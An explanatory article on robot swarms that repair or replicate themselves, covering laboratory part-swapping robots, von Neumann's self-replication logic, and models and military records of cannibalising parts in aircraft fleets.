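# Self-repairing and self-replicating machines that strip each other for parts

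## What self-repairing machine swarms are and how they can fail

A self-repairing machine swarm is a group of machines that repair one another without human help. Engineers propose such swarms mainly for places that no technician can reach. Bererton and Khosla (2001), in *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities*, foresaw largely self-sufficient robot colonies on distant planets and in harsh environments on Earth. Other designers have also proposed machines that build new machines. All these plans need parts, and when the supplier is far away, the nearest working motor is usually inside another robot. A group can benefit considerably from sharing parts, but it can also reach a point where some machines keep running only by dismantling working neighbours.

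If a drive motor fails in one of ten wheeled robots on Mars and no shipment is due, the nearest replacement may be in a working robot a few metres away. Hardware that can move parts between robots exists, but only in the laboratory. *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair* (Davis, Sevimli and colleagues, 2016) describes Hex-DMR II, a team of small six-sided robots built from plug-in modules around a central hub. Each robot needs seven modules to do all its tasks: three drive modules, each with a motor and a wheel, and one module each for power, control, manipulation and vision. The repairing robot finds the broken one by coloured markers on its hub and circles it, reading barcodes, until it faces the faulty module. It docks, unscrews the module and backs away. Then it has to drop the faulty module, fetch a good one (a spare, or one scavenged from another robot) and screw it into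 the gap. Davis and colleagues demonstrated the autonomous removal and the autonomous insertion of a power module, with two robots that started 61 cm apart. They left diagnosing which module is faulty to a later paper.

Self-repair means that a machine, or others in its group, restores its function without human help. Self-replication is much harder. It means building a working copy of a machine, and the copy must be able to build further copies. Hex-DMR II performs some of the steps of self-repair but none of the steps of self-replication.

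Cannibalisation, a term from the maintenance of aircraft and other fleets, means taking a working part from one machine to repair another. The machine that loses the part is the donor. A hulk is a donor that was already out of service and is now used only for parts. A deficit is a missing or broken part that keeps a machine from working. Cannibalisation may help the group or hurt it. Parasitism is narrower, and means that a machine keeps itself running, or gets copies of itself made, in a way that does more harm than good to the others whose parts or machinery it uses. Neither word implies a motive, since a robot can be a parasite just because its repair rule doesn't include the effect on the donor.

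### Repair from a closed stock of parts

If nobody adds parts to the group, repair can only move the existing working parts around. For each type of part, the number of working parts divided by the number one machine needs, rounded down, is how many machines that type can supply. The smallest of these results is the most machines the group can run at once.

Each Hex-DMR II robot has three drive modules. Suppose that in a group of ten, six robots each have one module fail. Without exchanging parts, only four robots still run. But twenty-four of the thirty modules still work, enough for eight robots. Stripping two of the broken robots yields four good modules, which repair the other four. The only argument for cannibalisation, and a strong one, is that it keeps more robots working, in this case eight instead of four.

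The gain from repair depends on which robots give up which modules. Suppose that four of the broken robots each receive a drive module from a different intact robot. Four robots start and four stop, so the number working stays at four. Davis and colleagues count a robot as being in a "fault state" if it lacks a module it needs, even when all its other modules work perfectly, so by their definition each transfer only moves a fault from one robot to another. If two of the intact robots had instead given up all three of their modules, the group could have repaired all six broken robots and had eight working. The missing modules need to end up concentrated in few machines. A rule that lets each broken robot take parts from its nearest neighbour does not ensure this, so a group repairing itself from a closed stock of parts has to allocate them by deciding which machines to run and which to sacrifice.

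Repair also has drawbacks. In *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, Bererton and Khosla (2002) modelled how much more work a team gets done when its robots can repair each other, and found some scenarios in which repair was unlikely to help. In *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu (2005) objected that this model ignored the effects on the robot doing the repair, which in most cases delays its own task and raises its own chance of failure. The model also covered only what they called "cannibalistic repair", in which all replacement parts come from failed robots.

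Their alternative starts from a simple mission. A team must travel for *D* days and every robot must work at the end. With one spare module, the probability of success is

*P* = *T*^*D* + *D* · *T*^(*D*−1) · *F* · *R*

where *T* is the chance that all robots get through a day, *F* the chance that some but not all of them fail in a day, and *R* the chance that the repair leaves the whole team working. The first term covers a journey without failures. The second covers a journey with one failure, on any of the *D* days, and a successful repair. For two robots and six days, Stancliff and colleagues got 0.99676 with no spare and 0.999994 with one spare module. A whole third robot in place of the module gave 0.999992, slightly less, at a far higher cost of transport. These figures flatter repair somewhat, since the model lets one spare replace any type of module. They also show where the benefit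 comes from. Both robots have to survive, so neither can act as a donor, and everything depends on a part that the team brought with it. Once that part is in use, the stock is closed.

A group of machines escapes this limit to the extent that it can make all its own parts. Closure is the degree to which a replicating system can make all its own parts, energy supply and instructions. Full closure is hard. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon that would refine lunar soil, cast its own components and run on solar cells. But the designers thought it might be practical to ship the microchips from Earth, and they found that growth would depend on chlorine, which the factory needed to extract aluminium and which is very rare in lunar soil. Partial closure therefore reduces the allocation problem to a few scarce items but doesn't remove it. It also gives the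 supplier of those items a possible kill switch, because withholding them could stop the population. Today's robots are nowhere near closure. Even the Truss Link robots in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), which grow by taking modules from their surroundings and from other robots, make no modules and need a continued supply of them.

### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in the late 1940s. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes his machine as having three working units and a tape of coded instructions that describe a machine. A constructor builds whatever machine the tape describes, a copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller coordinates the two.

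To reproduce, the machine needs a tape that describes its constructor, copier and controller. The constructor reads the tape and builds a second set of all three. The copier makes a second tape, which goes into the new machine so that it can repeat the process. Because the tape is used once as instructions and once as text to copy, von Neumann's tape only has to describe the machinery, not itself. A tape that described itself would also have to describe that description, and so on without end.

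This arrangement determines which errors are inherited. If the constructor makes a mistake and leaves a weak joint in one offspring, that machine may work badly or not at all, but its tape still describes a sound joint, so any machine it manages to build starts from the correct plan. If the copier makes a mistake, the altered tape directs the construction of the next machine and is itself copied, so every later generation carries the change. Most such changes would wreck the machine. A few would leave it working but slightly different, and natural selection can act on that difference if it affects how many copies the machine leaves. Von Neumann considered this a merit because he wanted machines whose complexity could increase from one generation to the next.

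Von Neumann left out much of what would matter to a real swarm. His first, mechanical version assumed a "sea" of spare parts from which the machine could draw its components. He postponed the problem of fuel, and Taylor and Dorin point out that the design has no system for self-maintenance, so outside damage would easily disable it. The only version he worked out in detail ran on a grid of cells, where a single machine with its tape would take up about 200,000 cells, and nobody implemented even a simplified form until 1995. His theory accounts for heredity in machines but not for scarcity and wear, the two conditions that would make one machine worth dismantling for another.

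### Four different failures

Discussions of swarms that go wrong often run together four failures with different causes.

A group of machines can use up its shared supply of parts even if none of them replicate, because parts wear out and the supply is limited. Bad allocation makes the group fail sooner by leaving many machines each lacking one working part. Parasitism can also occur without evolution, as when a robot is programmed to take the nearest working motor regardless of the donor's condition.

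A group can also spread faults through its own repairs. If a repairing robot mistakes a bad module for a good one, it will install the fault in a machine that needed only a working part. A repairing robot with a damaged manipulator may harm every machine it docks with. This can happen even when parts are plentiful, because the cause is a wrong diagnosis or a damaged repairer. That is one reason the step missing from the Hex-DMR II demonstration is so important.

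Parasitic machines can evolve without anyone designing them, but only if machines copy themselves and pass on their copying errors. For example, a replicator's tape might lose the instructions for making motors but keep those for fetching them. The replicator would then skip a slow part of the work and take its motors from machines that still make them. If that lets it reproduce faster, its descendants will spread until the motor-makers they depend on become rare. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli observed similar parasitism in software, in experiments he began in 1953, among patterns of numbers that copied themselves in a computer's memory.

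The failure best known to the public is runaway growth, or "grey goo". The engineer Eric Drexler coined the term in *Engines of Creation* (1986) for a hypothetical case in which tiny self-replicating machines multiply until they have consumed the living world. In his example, a replicator in a bottle of chemicals copies itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are more than 68 billion replicators, and growth stops when the chemicals run out. This kind of failure can happen without any copying errors, and it damages the surroundings rather than other machines. Once the raw material ran out, the machines themselves might be the richest remaining source of finished parts, but this is an inference and not part of Drexler's idea. He later regretted the term, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that large-scale manufacturing does not need machines that can replicate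 on their own.

Of the four failures, only runaway growth and evolved parasites require replication, and only evolved parasites also require heritable variation. Taylor and Dorin distinguish a "standard-replicator", which builds faithful copies of itself and is enough for grey goo, from an "evo-replicator", which passes on variations and so could give rise to parasites. They also describe "maker-replicators", which produce useful goods as well as copies of themselves, and note that people who work on these usually treat evolution as a danger to design out. Precautions against one failure may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Perfect copying doesn't help a repair team that never copies itself, and a generous supply of spares would replenish a drained stock but also feed runaway growth.

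Fiction writers and scientists explored many of these ideas early, though their stories and forecasts are not evidence. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a machine that keeps humanity alive collapses because its "mending apparatus" has itself fallen into disrepair. Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), excerpted at length in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), describes automatic factories that nobody can call off and that keep sending out search teams for the last scraps of ore. In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), self-copying metal crabs are set to compete on a desert island, where an evolved crab eventually kills their inventor for the metal in his teeth. Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) imagines a planet dominated by swarms of tiny machines, the product of a long mechanical evolution. Among scientists, J. D. Bernal suggested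 in 1929 that self-reproducing space colonies would compete for sunlight and asteroid material. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, warned that self-reproducing machines, "used unwisely", offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster", though he also expected that wise use of them could end economic hardship.

### What stands in for a real case

No parasitic machine swarm is known to have arisen in the field, but this is only mildly reassuring because hardly anything in the field could have become one. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories in which robots build robots "have never existed in the real world". Repair among robots is only slightly further along. In 2016, Davis and colleagues knew of only three projects in which a team of robots with specialised modules could repair one of its members.

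The evidence therefore comes from systems that share some features with such a swarm and lack others. Laboratory robots show that machines can exchange parts. Freitas and Merkle describe an early pair, built by Curt Bererton at Carnegie Mellon University, that could swap all their electrical modules with a forklift mechanism. These demonstrations use a handful of robots, often with a person at the controls, and end long before anything could run short. Aircraft fleets provide real records of cannibalisation under shortage, but mechanics and commanders choose which aircraft to strip. Outages in working computer systems show that automatic recovery can make a failure worse, though these systems run out of processing capacity rather than motors. Mathematical models of repair networks describe how repairs and faults spread among many members, but under rules that the modeller chose.

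The best evidence on evolved parasites comes from self-copying programs and replicating molecules, where researchers can watch parasites appear and count them. These replicators are far simpler than any robot, and their raw materials are far easier to get. Self-replicating space probes would be the fullest example of the problem, since they would copy themselves across the galaxy with no supplier. Everything written about their parasites and predators rests on models.

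## Robots that take parts from other robots

Replacing a part takes five steps: detecting the fault and tracing it to a part, removing that part, fetching a working one, fitting it, and checking that the machine runs again. Laboratory robots have done most of these steps individually, but none of the robots described below has completed all five without human help.

### The Truss Link

At Columbia University, Wyder and colleagues built robots that grow by picking up parts, and published the study in *Science Advances* in July 2025. Their module, the Truss Link, is a bar that is 28 cm long and weighs 280 g. Two motors can extend it to 43 cm. Each end holds a freely turning magnetic ball. When two ends come close, the balls rotate until they attract each other, so links can connect from a wide range of angles, and several can join at one point. To detach, a link fully retracts its end, which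 draws the ball back inside its shell until the bond breaks. A spring resets the ball when the link extends again.

Forcing two ends apart takes about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of five links. Each link carries batteries, a small processor and a Wi-Fi antenna. It can measure its battery voltage but cannot sense its surroundings.

Wyder and colleagues call the growth of such robots "robot metabolism" if it meets two conditions. The robot must grow without active physical support from any outside system, except for help from robots made of the same components. It may take in only energy and material from outside, and the material must be robots or robot parts and can't include new types of component.

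These conditions rule out physical help from a factory arm or a person, but they allow a person at a keyboard and a carefully shaped floor. The experiments depended on both. In every physical experiment, an operator either sent commands to selected links or started preprogrammed sequences for crawling and toppling. The sequences ran without feedback, so a robot that began to slip sideways kept making the same movements.

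### From six links to a walking tetrahedron

The main experiment used seven links on a sloping, carpeted course 3.9 m long. Six links started separately. Three joined into a triangle and three into a three-pointed star, and the triangle then connected to the star to make a flat shape called a diamond-with-tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against a weighted cylinder and folded up until its tail met its tip, forming a tetrahedron, a pyramid with one link for each of its six edges. Further along, the tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

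Each new shape can do something the earlier ones cannot. A single link only crawls forwards and backwards, while a triangle or a star can steer around an obstacle. The diamond-with-tail can get over a ledge 25 mm high, and the tetrahedron can topple onto obstacles that stop the flat shapes.

Folding into a tetrahedron was the hard part because the tail hangs from a single joint and swings freely. Over 37 attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet while the operator learned to control the tail. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last change to the course. Because this count stops at the first success, it gives only a rough idea of how often the fold would work.

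Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each to find out which shapes would form by chance. Each run used random starting positions in the same part of the course and random motor commands. A diamond-with-tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs. A triangle and a star existed at the same time in only 9.2%, so most of the diamonds formed by a different route from the one in the physical experiment. No run produced a tetrahedron, which suggests a chance below about 0.15% per run. The team argues that more runs and more time would have produced some, and that links could therefore "grow" even if they moved at random. But a practised operator steered the physical tetrahedron, so it shows only that the fold is possible.

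Adding a seventh link as a walking stick raised the tetrahedron's speed down a 10° slope by more than 66.5%, a figure the university's announcement also quotes. The gain comes entirely from faster crawling cycles, which take 16 seconds with the stick and 36 seconds without it, though each cycle carries the robot about a quarter less far. The robot's progress is also far more erratic with the stick, because it tends to turn away from the slope. The standard deviation of its progress per cycle was about three quarters of the average, compared with about 2% for the plain tetrahedron. The team calculated the 66.5% after leaving out stretches of video in which a robot got stuck or crawled off the course.

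### Losing a link and finding another

In a second set of tests, the robots crawled off a 30 cm ledge and broke apart on landing. The magnetic joints give way before the links do, so every part still worked and the operator only had to rejoin them. The triangle, the star and the diamond-with-tail each recovered its shape at least once. The diamond's star half landed on top of its triangle half and had to shuffle off it, and closing the last joint then took about four minutes of manoeuvring. Several other attempts failed, some because links rolled out of reach.

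The test closest to a real repair replaced a "dead" link that a tetrahedron had been using as a walking stick. The tetrahedron first attached itself to a loose link on the ground. The old stick then ran its shutdown sequence, contracting fully and releasing its magnets, and rolled away down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, lifted the new link and swung it inside its frame. It was walking again with the new stick a little over six minutes after the start.

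In this test the failed part removed itself. A Truss Link is programmed to contract and let go when its battery falls below a critical level, while it still has the power to do so. Wyder and colleagues compare this to programmed cell death. A link with a jammed motor could not retract its magnets, and the experiment did not cover that case. The failed link was the tetrahedron's walking stick, which it could stand without. If one of the six edges had failed instead, the frame would have lost its rigidity when it needed to move and pick up a replacement.

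In the last experiment, one robot helped build another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick sat on a platform above a narrow slot and reached down through it. It lifted the point where a triangle and a star had joined, so that the star's two free links could connect to the triangle's other corners. The six links together weigh more than one magnetic joint can hold, so the helper had to brace its walking stick against the edge of the slot. The team needed 61 trials to find an arrangement that worked. After the final change, the team formed three tetrahedra in ten attempts. Operator error, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections were common causes of failure.

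No robot in these experiments pulled a link out of another working robot, although the study's subtitle refers to machines that grow "by consuming other machines". The walking stick and its replacement were lying loose on the course. When the triangle absorbed the star, an operator controlled both robots as they merged. Robots built from Truss Links have therefore salvaged loose parts and merged with each other. Stripping a neighbour would also pose a mechanical problem, since a robot would have to overcome the grip of the magnets or get the other robot's link to release itself.

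### Where the sequence breaks

Other teams have worked on repair more directly. Curt Bererton built a pair of forklift robots at Carnegie Mellon with Pradeep Khosla. Davis and colleagues point out that only certain subsystems of these robots were replaceable, and the drive was not among them. They meant their own Hex-DMR II to fill such gaps.

In both of those systems, a robot consists of different kinds of modules, so only another motor can replace a broken one. Other engineers use identical modules that join into a larger structure, where any free module can replace any failed one. *Self-Assembly and Self-Repair Method for a Distributed Mechanical System* (Tomita, Murata and colleagues, 1999) describes flat units that hold together and move around one another by switching electromagnets. *Self-assembly and Self-repair during Motion with Modular Robots* (Peck, Timmis and Tyrrell, 2022),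 from the University of York, describes wheeled modules called Omni-Pi-tent, which can dock with one another while the structure is driving.

The Hex-DMR II procedure starts after a fault has been detected. In *Testbed for Robotic Team-Assisted Repair*, Sevimli (2015) lists among its assumptions that the cause of the fault is already known. Freitas and Merkle credit Bererton's robots with fault detection and diagnosis. Bererton expected commercial robots to begin by just telling a human technician which component had failed, as a photocopier reports a paper jam.

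The York modules detected a failure on their own. Each module exchanges messages with its docked neighbours and treats a neighbour that goes silent as failed. In the hardware test, a switch disabled one module's wheels, communication and proximity sensing at once, and the modules around it detected the failure. Silence is easy to recognise, but the same check would miss a module that kept sending messages while its wheels dragged.

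Hex-DMR II does the removal step best. The repairing robot supplies the motor that turns the screw, so the faulty module needs no power and does not have to do anything. Davis and colleagues could reliably repeat the autonomous removal. A broken wheel on the lower level is harder to remove, because a third robot has to hold up the damaged one while the repairer takes out the wheel module.

The York team's repair stopped at the removal step. The team formed a T-shaped structure from its four modules and triggered a failure in the leading module. The others passed the lead to a new module as planned, but the two that should have dragged the failed one away did not have enough torque to move it with its wheels locked. The team then changed the program so that the failed module would still respond to driving commands, but it responded to only some of them. As with the Truss Link, removal now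 depended on help from the part that was supposed to have failed. Tomita and Murata's method avoids this problem by assuming that damage cuts a piece off the structure. The remaining units then partly dismantle and rebuild the shape, which Tomita and colleagues demonstrated in computer simulations.

In the autonomous insertion test of Hex-DMR II, the repairing robot already held the new module at the start. It fetched and fitted a module only under remote control. In that demonstration, a third robot carried a spare power module on its upper level, and the repairing robot had to remove it, place it on the third robot's lift, collect it at the lower level and fit it to the robot under repair. Sevimli reports 14 successes in 15 attempts. The robot under repair had no power module from the start, so even this longest demonstration did not include removing a faulty part.

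The systems with identical modules keep spare units nearby, so they don't have to search for a particular part. Tomita and Murata's structures begin with more units than the final shape needs, and the extras circulate around the edge until a place opens. In York's simulations, thirty modules shared an arena, and those outside the structure wandered until it recruited them by infrared signal. The York team had only four real modules and no spare, so it reset the failed module and let it return as its own replacement.

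In *Toward a Team of Robots with Repair Capabilities* (2000), Bererton and Khosla developed a camera-guided docking system that let a small robot line itself up with a teammate's module autonomously. They measured the starting positions from which docking succeeded and the average time it took. In their 2001 account, the final system was still teleoperated, and modules were removed and replaced on a test bed.

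Fitting a module is harder than removing one because the repairer has to align the module as well as itself. A module hanging from Hex-DMR II's manipulator sags or shifts slightly, sometimes enough to miss the socket, so autonomous insertion was less reliable than removal. The York modules docked successfully in 20 of 26 attempts while the recruiting module was moving. Most of the failed attempts timed out during the approach.

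Small failure rates compound over a repair. The general procedure in Sevimli's essay has 21 steps, several of which repeat earlier ones, and each depends on the one before. If every step worked 95% of the time, the whole procedure would succeed only about a third of the time. Sevimli judged a fully autonomous version of the three-robot repair "very unlikely" to succeed with the existing hardware.

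The last of the 21 steps is a check that the repair has solved the problem. In the remote-controlled runs, the human operator also watched every stage and corrected misalignments as they appeared. The high success rate therefore shows that the mechanism works under close human supervision.

York's results show why, throughout a repair, a machine must be able to tell which of its modules are connected. Each docking port had contact switches to detect an attached neighbour, but the ports had enough play for the switches to open while two modules were still firmly docked. As a result, the modules' shared list of connections soon became wrong. The team could work around this in software during assembly, but a repair involves so much undocking and redocking that the errors overwhelmed the workarounds. Peck and colleagues never completed a full repair in hardware, although the modules once partly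 rebuilt their structure.

Their simulations had gone much better. Each simulated structure had 7 to 15 modules, lost one while crossing 10 m of floor, and had to finish in its complete shape within 20 minutes. The team simulated 16 combinations of structure and failed module, with 100 runs for each of five repair strategies. Structures that stopped and broke the section beyond the failure into single modules before rebuilding it finished in time in 37% of runs. The same method without stopping succeeded in 90%, partly because a moving structure meets more free modules to recruit. Strategies that kept the detached groups whole succeeded in 68% to 76% of runs. They were sometimes faster, but large groups got lost on the way back. In the simulation, docking was instant and modules could always detect whether they were docked. The physical modules lacked both advantages, so the 90% result is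 evidence about the strategy but a poor guide to how the machines would perform.

Simulated assembly also succeeds less often as structures grow. Tomita and colleagues used an early method in which units moved at random until their connections matched a target. It assembled a triangle of ten units in 97% of simulations but a triangle of fifteen in only 73%. To make larger structures manageable, they switched to building outwards from a central unit, layer by layer.

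### Who chooses the donor

The Columbia team presents its work as a first step towards machines that will have to maintain themselves. In Columbia Engineering's announcement of the study, *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, co-author Hod Lipson concedes that self-reproducing robots bring to mind "bad sci-fi scenarios". But he argues that people are handing so much over to robots, from driving to defence, that humans cannot be relied on to maintain them all. Philippe Wyder expects the first uses in disaster recovery and space exploration. The paper calls for a "self-sustaining robot ecology" and describes the applications as distant but inevitable. It discusses growth, repair and reuse within this ecology, but not what happens when two robots need the same link.

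None of the experiments raised that problem, because the designers had decided in advance where the parts would come from. Hex-DMR II's procedure assigns a supporting robot that carries the spares, and Davis and colleagues define repair in such systems as using modules from storage or from another damaged robot. York's replacements were idle modules, and the Truss Links picked up parts the researchers had left on the carpet. Taking parts from any of these sources does the group little or no harm. The experiments therefore cannot show how a group would behave when the only suitable part is inside a working machine and removing it would reduce what the group can do.

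Robots built from identical modules have come closest to having a rule for choosing which machine gives up its parts. Peck and colleagues describe earlier work by Murray, developed largely in simulation, in which a structure splits up around a failed module. The pieces then compare scores for their "repair potential" to determine which one comes apart to supply modules and which one starts the rebuilding. In York's most developed strategy, the largest surviving piece can take over the lead, while smaller pieces are preferred for removing the failed module. These rules work because every module runs the same program and belongs to the same structure. Two separate robots with different jobs would need a way to compare the value of those jobs. They would also need accurate information about each other's condition, and York's modules could not keep an accurate record even of their own connections.

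Wyder and colleagues plan two ways to replace the human operator. One is a central controller, which they would first develop assuming it has perfect information about every link's position. The other would let each link respond to its own sensors, signals from its neighbours and a shared goal. A central controller could compare a donor's loss with a recipient's gain. Under local control, the outcome would depend on what the shared goal measures. If it rewarded each robot for its own walking speed, the measure used to show the benefit of the seventh link, a link taken from a working neighbour would count as much as one found on the ground.

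## What cannibalising parts does to a fleet

Aircraft maintenance crews routinely decide whether to strip one aircraft to repair another, though no laboratory robot has yet had to make a similar decision about a working neighbour. Mathematicians have studied the crews' decisions since the 1960s, and the US armed forces have counted hundreds of thousands of them. Aircraft fleets have an advantage over robot swarms because people choose which machine to strip and new parts usually arrive eventually. But the basic arithmetic is the same for both, because it depends only on which parts still work and where they are.

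### Moving shortages to where they do least harm

In 1968, Hirsch, Meisner and Boll modelled what happens when a part fails and no spare is left. In their model, any position that uses the same type of part can supply a replacement, and working parts move between these positions until the shortage is where it harms performance least. Suppose an aircraft uses the same bulb in its landing light and in its cabin. If the landing light's bulb fails, a mechanic can replace it with the cabin bulb, so the aircraft can land at night even though it is still one bulb short.

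*The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization* (Simon, 1972) extthe model to cases in which the rules forbid some of these moves. It gives ways to calculate the probability of each level of performance from the system's structure, cannibalisation rules, spares and part reliability. Real fleets face such restrictions. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002), from the research organisation CNA, reports that about a quarter of the parts in an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalise, compared with only about ten items in the A-10 attack aircraft.

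A small example shows how much the choice of donor matters. Ten machines of the same design each need five parts, one each of types A to E. Five machines are complete, and each of the other five lacks a different part. Without transfers, five machines work.

Now suppose that the group strips the machine that lacks part A. Its B, C, D and E still work, and each of the other four broken machines needs one of them. After four transfers, nine machines work and the tenth is an empty frame. The group is still five parts short, but all five are now missing from the same machine. No other allocation could get more than nine machines working, because the group has only nine working parts of each type.

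Removing and refitting a part can ruin it. If this happens with probability 0.1 in each transfer, the expected number of working machines is

5 + 4 × 0.9 = 8.6

All four repairs succeed about 66% of the time. If two or more fail, the group can strip one of the still-broken machines to repair the others, but this raises the expected number of working machines only to about 8.65. Even if half of all transfers ruined the part, the first four would still bring the expected number to seven. The donor was already out of service, so a ruined part does not stop a running machine.

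As the Hex-DMR II example showed, taking a single part from a working machine gains the group nothing even if the transfer succeeds, because one machine starts and another stops. If the transfer fails, the donor stops and the recipient stays broken, so the group loses a machine. Suppose each of the five broken machines takes its missing part from a different working one. All five donors stop and, on average, 4.5 recipients start, which leaves 4.5 working machines instead of 8.6, with the same parts and failure rate. However, a machine that chose donors for its own benefit would have no reason to prefer the better plan.

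Stripping a working machine is useful only if it supplies several parts. In a fleet of ten machines with five broken, one working machine could supply the parts to repair all five. Nine machines would then work if every transfer succeeded, or 8.5 on average if each transfer had a 10% chance of failing.

The gain also depends on where the broken machines are and what they lack. If three of the broken machines were at one site and two at another, and the sites could not exchange parts, each site would have to strip one broken machine for parts. At most eight machines would then work, instead of nine. If all five broken machines lacked the same type of part, cannibalisation could not repair any of them.

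### Cannibalising instead of waiting

In a fleet with a supplier, a broken aircraft would usually get its part eventually. The benefit of cannibalisation is then the waiting time it saves. Hoover and colleagues modelled this saving to predict how often a squadron must cannibalise to reach a given readiness target. They measure readiness as the share of time in which an aircraft can perform all its missions:

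*A* = *U* / (*U* + *M* + *S*)

Here *U* is the average time an aircraft runs before it breaks down, *M* is the average time the repair work takes, and *S* is the average time spent waiting for a part. The waiting time is

*S* = (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*) × *w*

where *g* is the share of needed parts that the local store has in stock, *c* is the share of the remaining parts that mechanics take from another aircraft, and *w* is the average wait for a delivery.

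In the paper's numerical example, an aircraft runs for one day between breakdowns, repair work takes 0.1 days, the store has 75% of the parts needed, and a delivery takes five days. Without cannibalisation, the average wait for a part is 1.25 days and the formula gives about 43% readiness. To reach 60%, mechanics must cannibalise for about 55% of the parts the store lacks. The example assumes one failure for every two hours of flying, so this comes to 6.8 cannibalisations per 100 flight hours. If they cannibalised for every missing part, the rate would be 12.5 per 100 flight hours and readiness would reach about 91%.

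These gains are so large partly because the model assumes that cannibalising takes no time and does no damage, and that the donor always has the part. The readiness figures also exclude the donors. Hoover and colleagues' correction is to multiply readiness by the share of aircraft that are not donors. If one aircraft in ten is a donor, a readiness of 60% becomes 54% for the whole fleet, still well above the 43% it would have by waiting for deliveries. If three in ten are donors, it becomes 42%, slightly worse than waiting.

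The assumption that the donor always has the part is reasonable only while deliveries continue. In the 60% case, nine flying aircraft would take about 22 parts a month from a single donor. If replacements arrive after five days, the donor lacks only about four parts at any time, so it probably still has the next part needed. Without deliveries, it would lack all 22 after a month and more after the next. The formula therefore cannot be trusted for a closed stock, where no new parts arrive. As *w* grows without limit, the required rate rises towards 12.5, which means cannibalising for every missing part, but with waits that long the donors run out.

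Hoover and colleagues also considered making mechanics wait a fixed time before they cannibalise. They found that if delivery times follow an exponential distribution, the length of this wait doesn't change how many cannibalisations a squadron needs to reach its target. Under that distribution, the average remaining wait for a part that is already a week late is the same as for a part ordered today, so a transfer saves the same time on average whenever it happens. If mechanics could see which deliveries were about to arrive, they could save their transfers for the longest delays.

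### One donor or any donor

*A Hierarchical Coloured Petri Net Model of Fleet Maintenance with Cannibalisation*, a paper from the University of Nottingham, presents a model that tracks every part, so donors can run out. A Petri net represents a process as tokens that move between places when events occur. Here the tokens stand for aircraft, parts and missions, and a computer draws failure and repair times at random.

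The simulated fleet has 50 identical aircraft with ten parts each, and an aircraft needs all ten to fly. The fleet has to fly 45 missions of 16 hours every day for five years. About three parts fail per day. Workshops restore them to new condition, which takes more than 100 hours on average, and return them as spares, so shortages are temporary.

The paper compares three policies over 200 simulations each. Under the first, mechanics never cannibalise. Under the "unrestricted" policy, they can take parts from any aircraft already out of service, but not from a working one. Under the third, a working aircraft is withdrawn for 30 days as the donor, or "cannibalisation bird". Mechanics take parts only from this aircraft, then restore it while another takes its place. Under all three policies, they start a repair only if they can find every part the aircraft lacks, so that they don't strip one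 aircraft and still leave another incomplete.

The table gives average results for a fleet that starts without spares. It includes a further test with four designated donors at a time.

| Policy | Time able to fly missions | Missions aborted | Cannibalisations per 100 missions | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cannibalisation | 70.5% | 26.6% | 0 | $38.4 million |
| One designated donor | 85.0% | 12.0% | 0.74 | $44.1 million |
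| Four designated donors | 87.6% | 9.1% | 2.67 | $45.6 million |
| Any aircraft out of service | 87.6% | 9.5% | 4.02 | $45.9 million |

Designating a single donor provides most of the benefit with very few transfers. Judging by the figures, each donor loses about nine of its ten parts during its month in that role. This concentrates shortages as in the ten-machine example, and it happens every month. Using a single donor also worked better than buying one spare of each part without cannibalising, which kept aircraft able to fly 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that one spare of each part was too few for so many failures and such slow repairs.

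According to the paper, unrestricted cannibalisation keeps more aircraft flying than taking parts from a designated donor, but requires many more transfers. That is true with one donor, but with four, the fleet was just as available as under the unrestricted policy and aborted slightly fewer missions, with a third fewer cannibalisations. Results were worse with five donors, probably because the fleet needs 45 of its 50 aircraft every day, so five donors leave it with no reserve.

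Mechanics also cannibalise fewer parts when each donor serves longer. With four donors that each served for five days, they made 10.55 cannibalisations per 100 missions, because they were constantly restoring one donor and stripping the next. When each donor served for 30 days, they made 2.67. Longer periods reduced the rate further but hardly improved availability.

Cannibalisation increased both in-flight breakdowns and total costs, mostly because the fleet flew more. Without spares, breakdowns in the air rose from 5.9% of required missions to between 7.1% and 7.3%, but stayed at about 7.5% of the missions that took off. Total costs rose by 15% to 19%, while the cost per completed mission fell from about $638 to between $610 and $617. These results depend on the model's favourable assumptions that transfers never damage a part and that there are always enough mechanics.

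Diaz, Muñoz-Añasco and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation model for the study of maintenance actions*, tested the effect of late deliveries. Their system has ten units that run a fixed route. Each unit has 16 parts in four modules and fails if any part fails. Unlike the CNA model, their model includes the time needed to remove a part from the donor. With parts available at once and repairs made only after failures, an average of 99.7% of the units were operational over a year. When deliveries took 30 days, this fell to 88.9%. Cannibalisation from donors that changed every 15 days raised it to 94.1% and cut the average repair time from 192 to 109 hours.

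Late in the year, the share of operational units at times fell below the average, to between 30% and 40%, even with cannibalisation. Replacing parts on a schedule before they failed kept 99.5% of the units operational despite the same delay. Scheduled replacement is better than cannibalisation if a supplier can provide the parts, but a group with a closed stock has no replacements.

### What the US forces recorded

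*Military Aircraft* (2001), a GAO audit for the US Congress, found that the US Air Force and Navy reported about 850,000 cannibalisations in fiscal years 1996 to 2000. These took about 5.3 million extra hours of maintenance, as much work as 500 mechanics would do full-time in five years. The fleets often lacked the careful mechanics and accurate records that models of cannibalisation assume.

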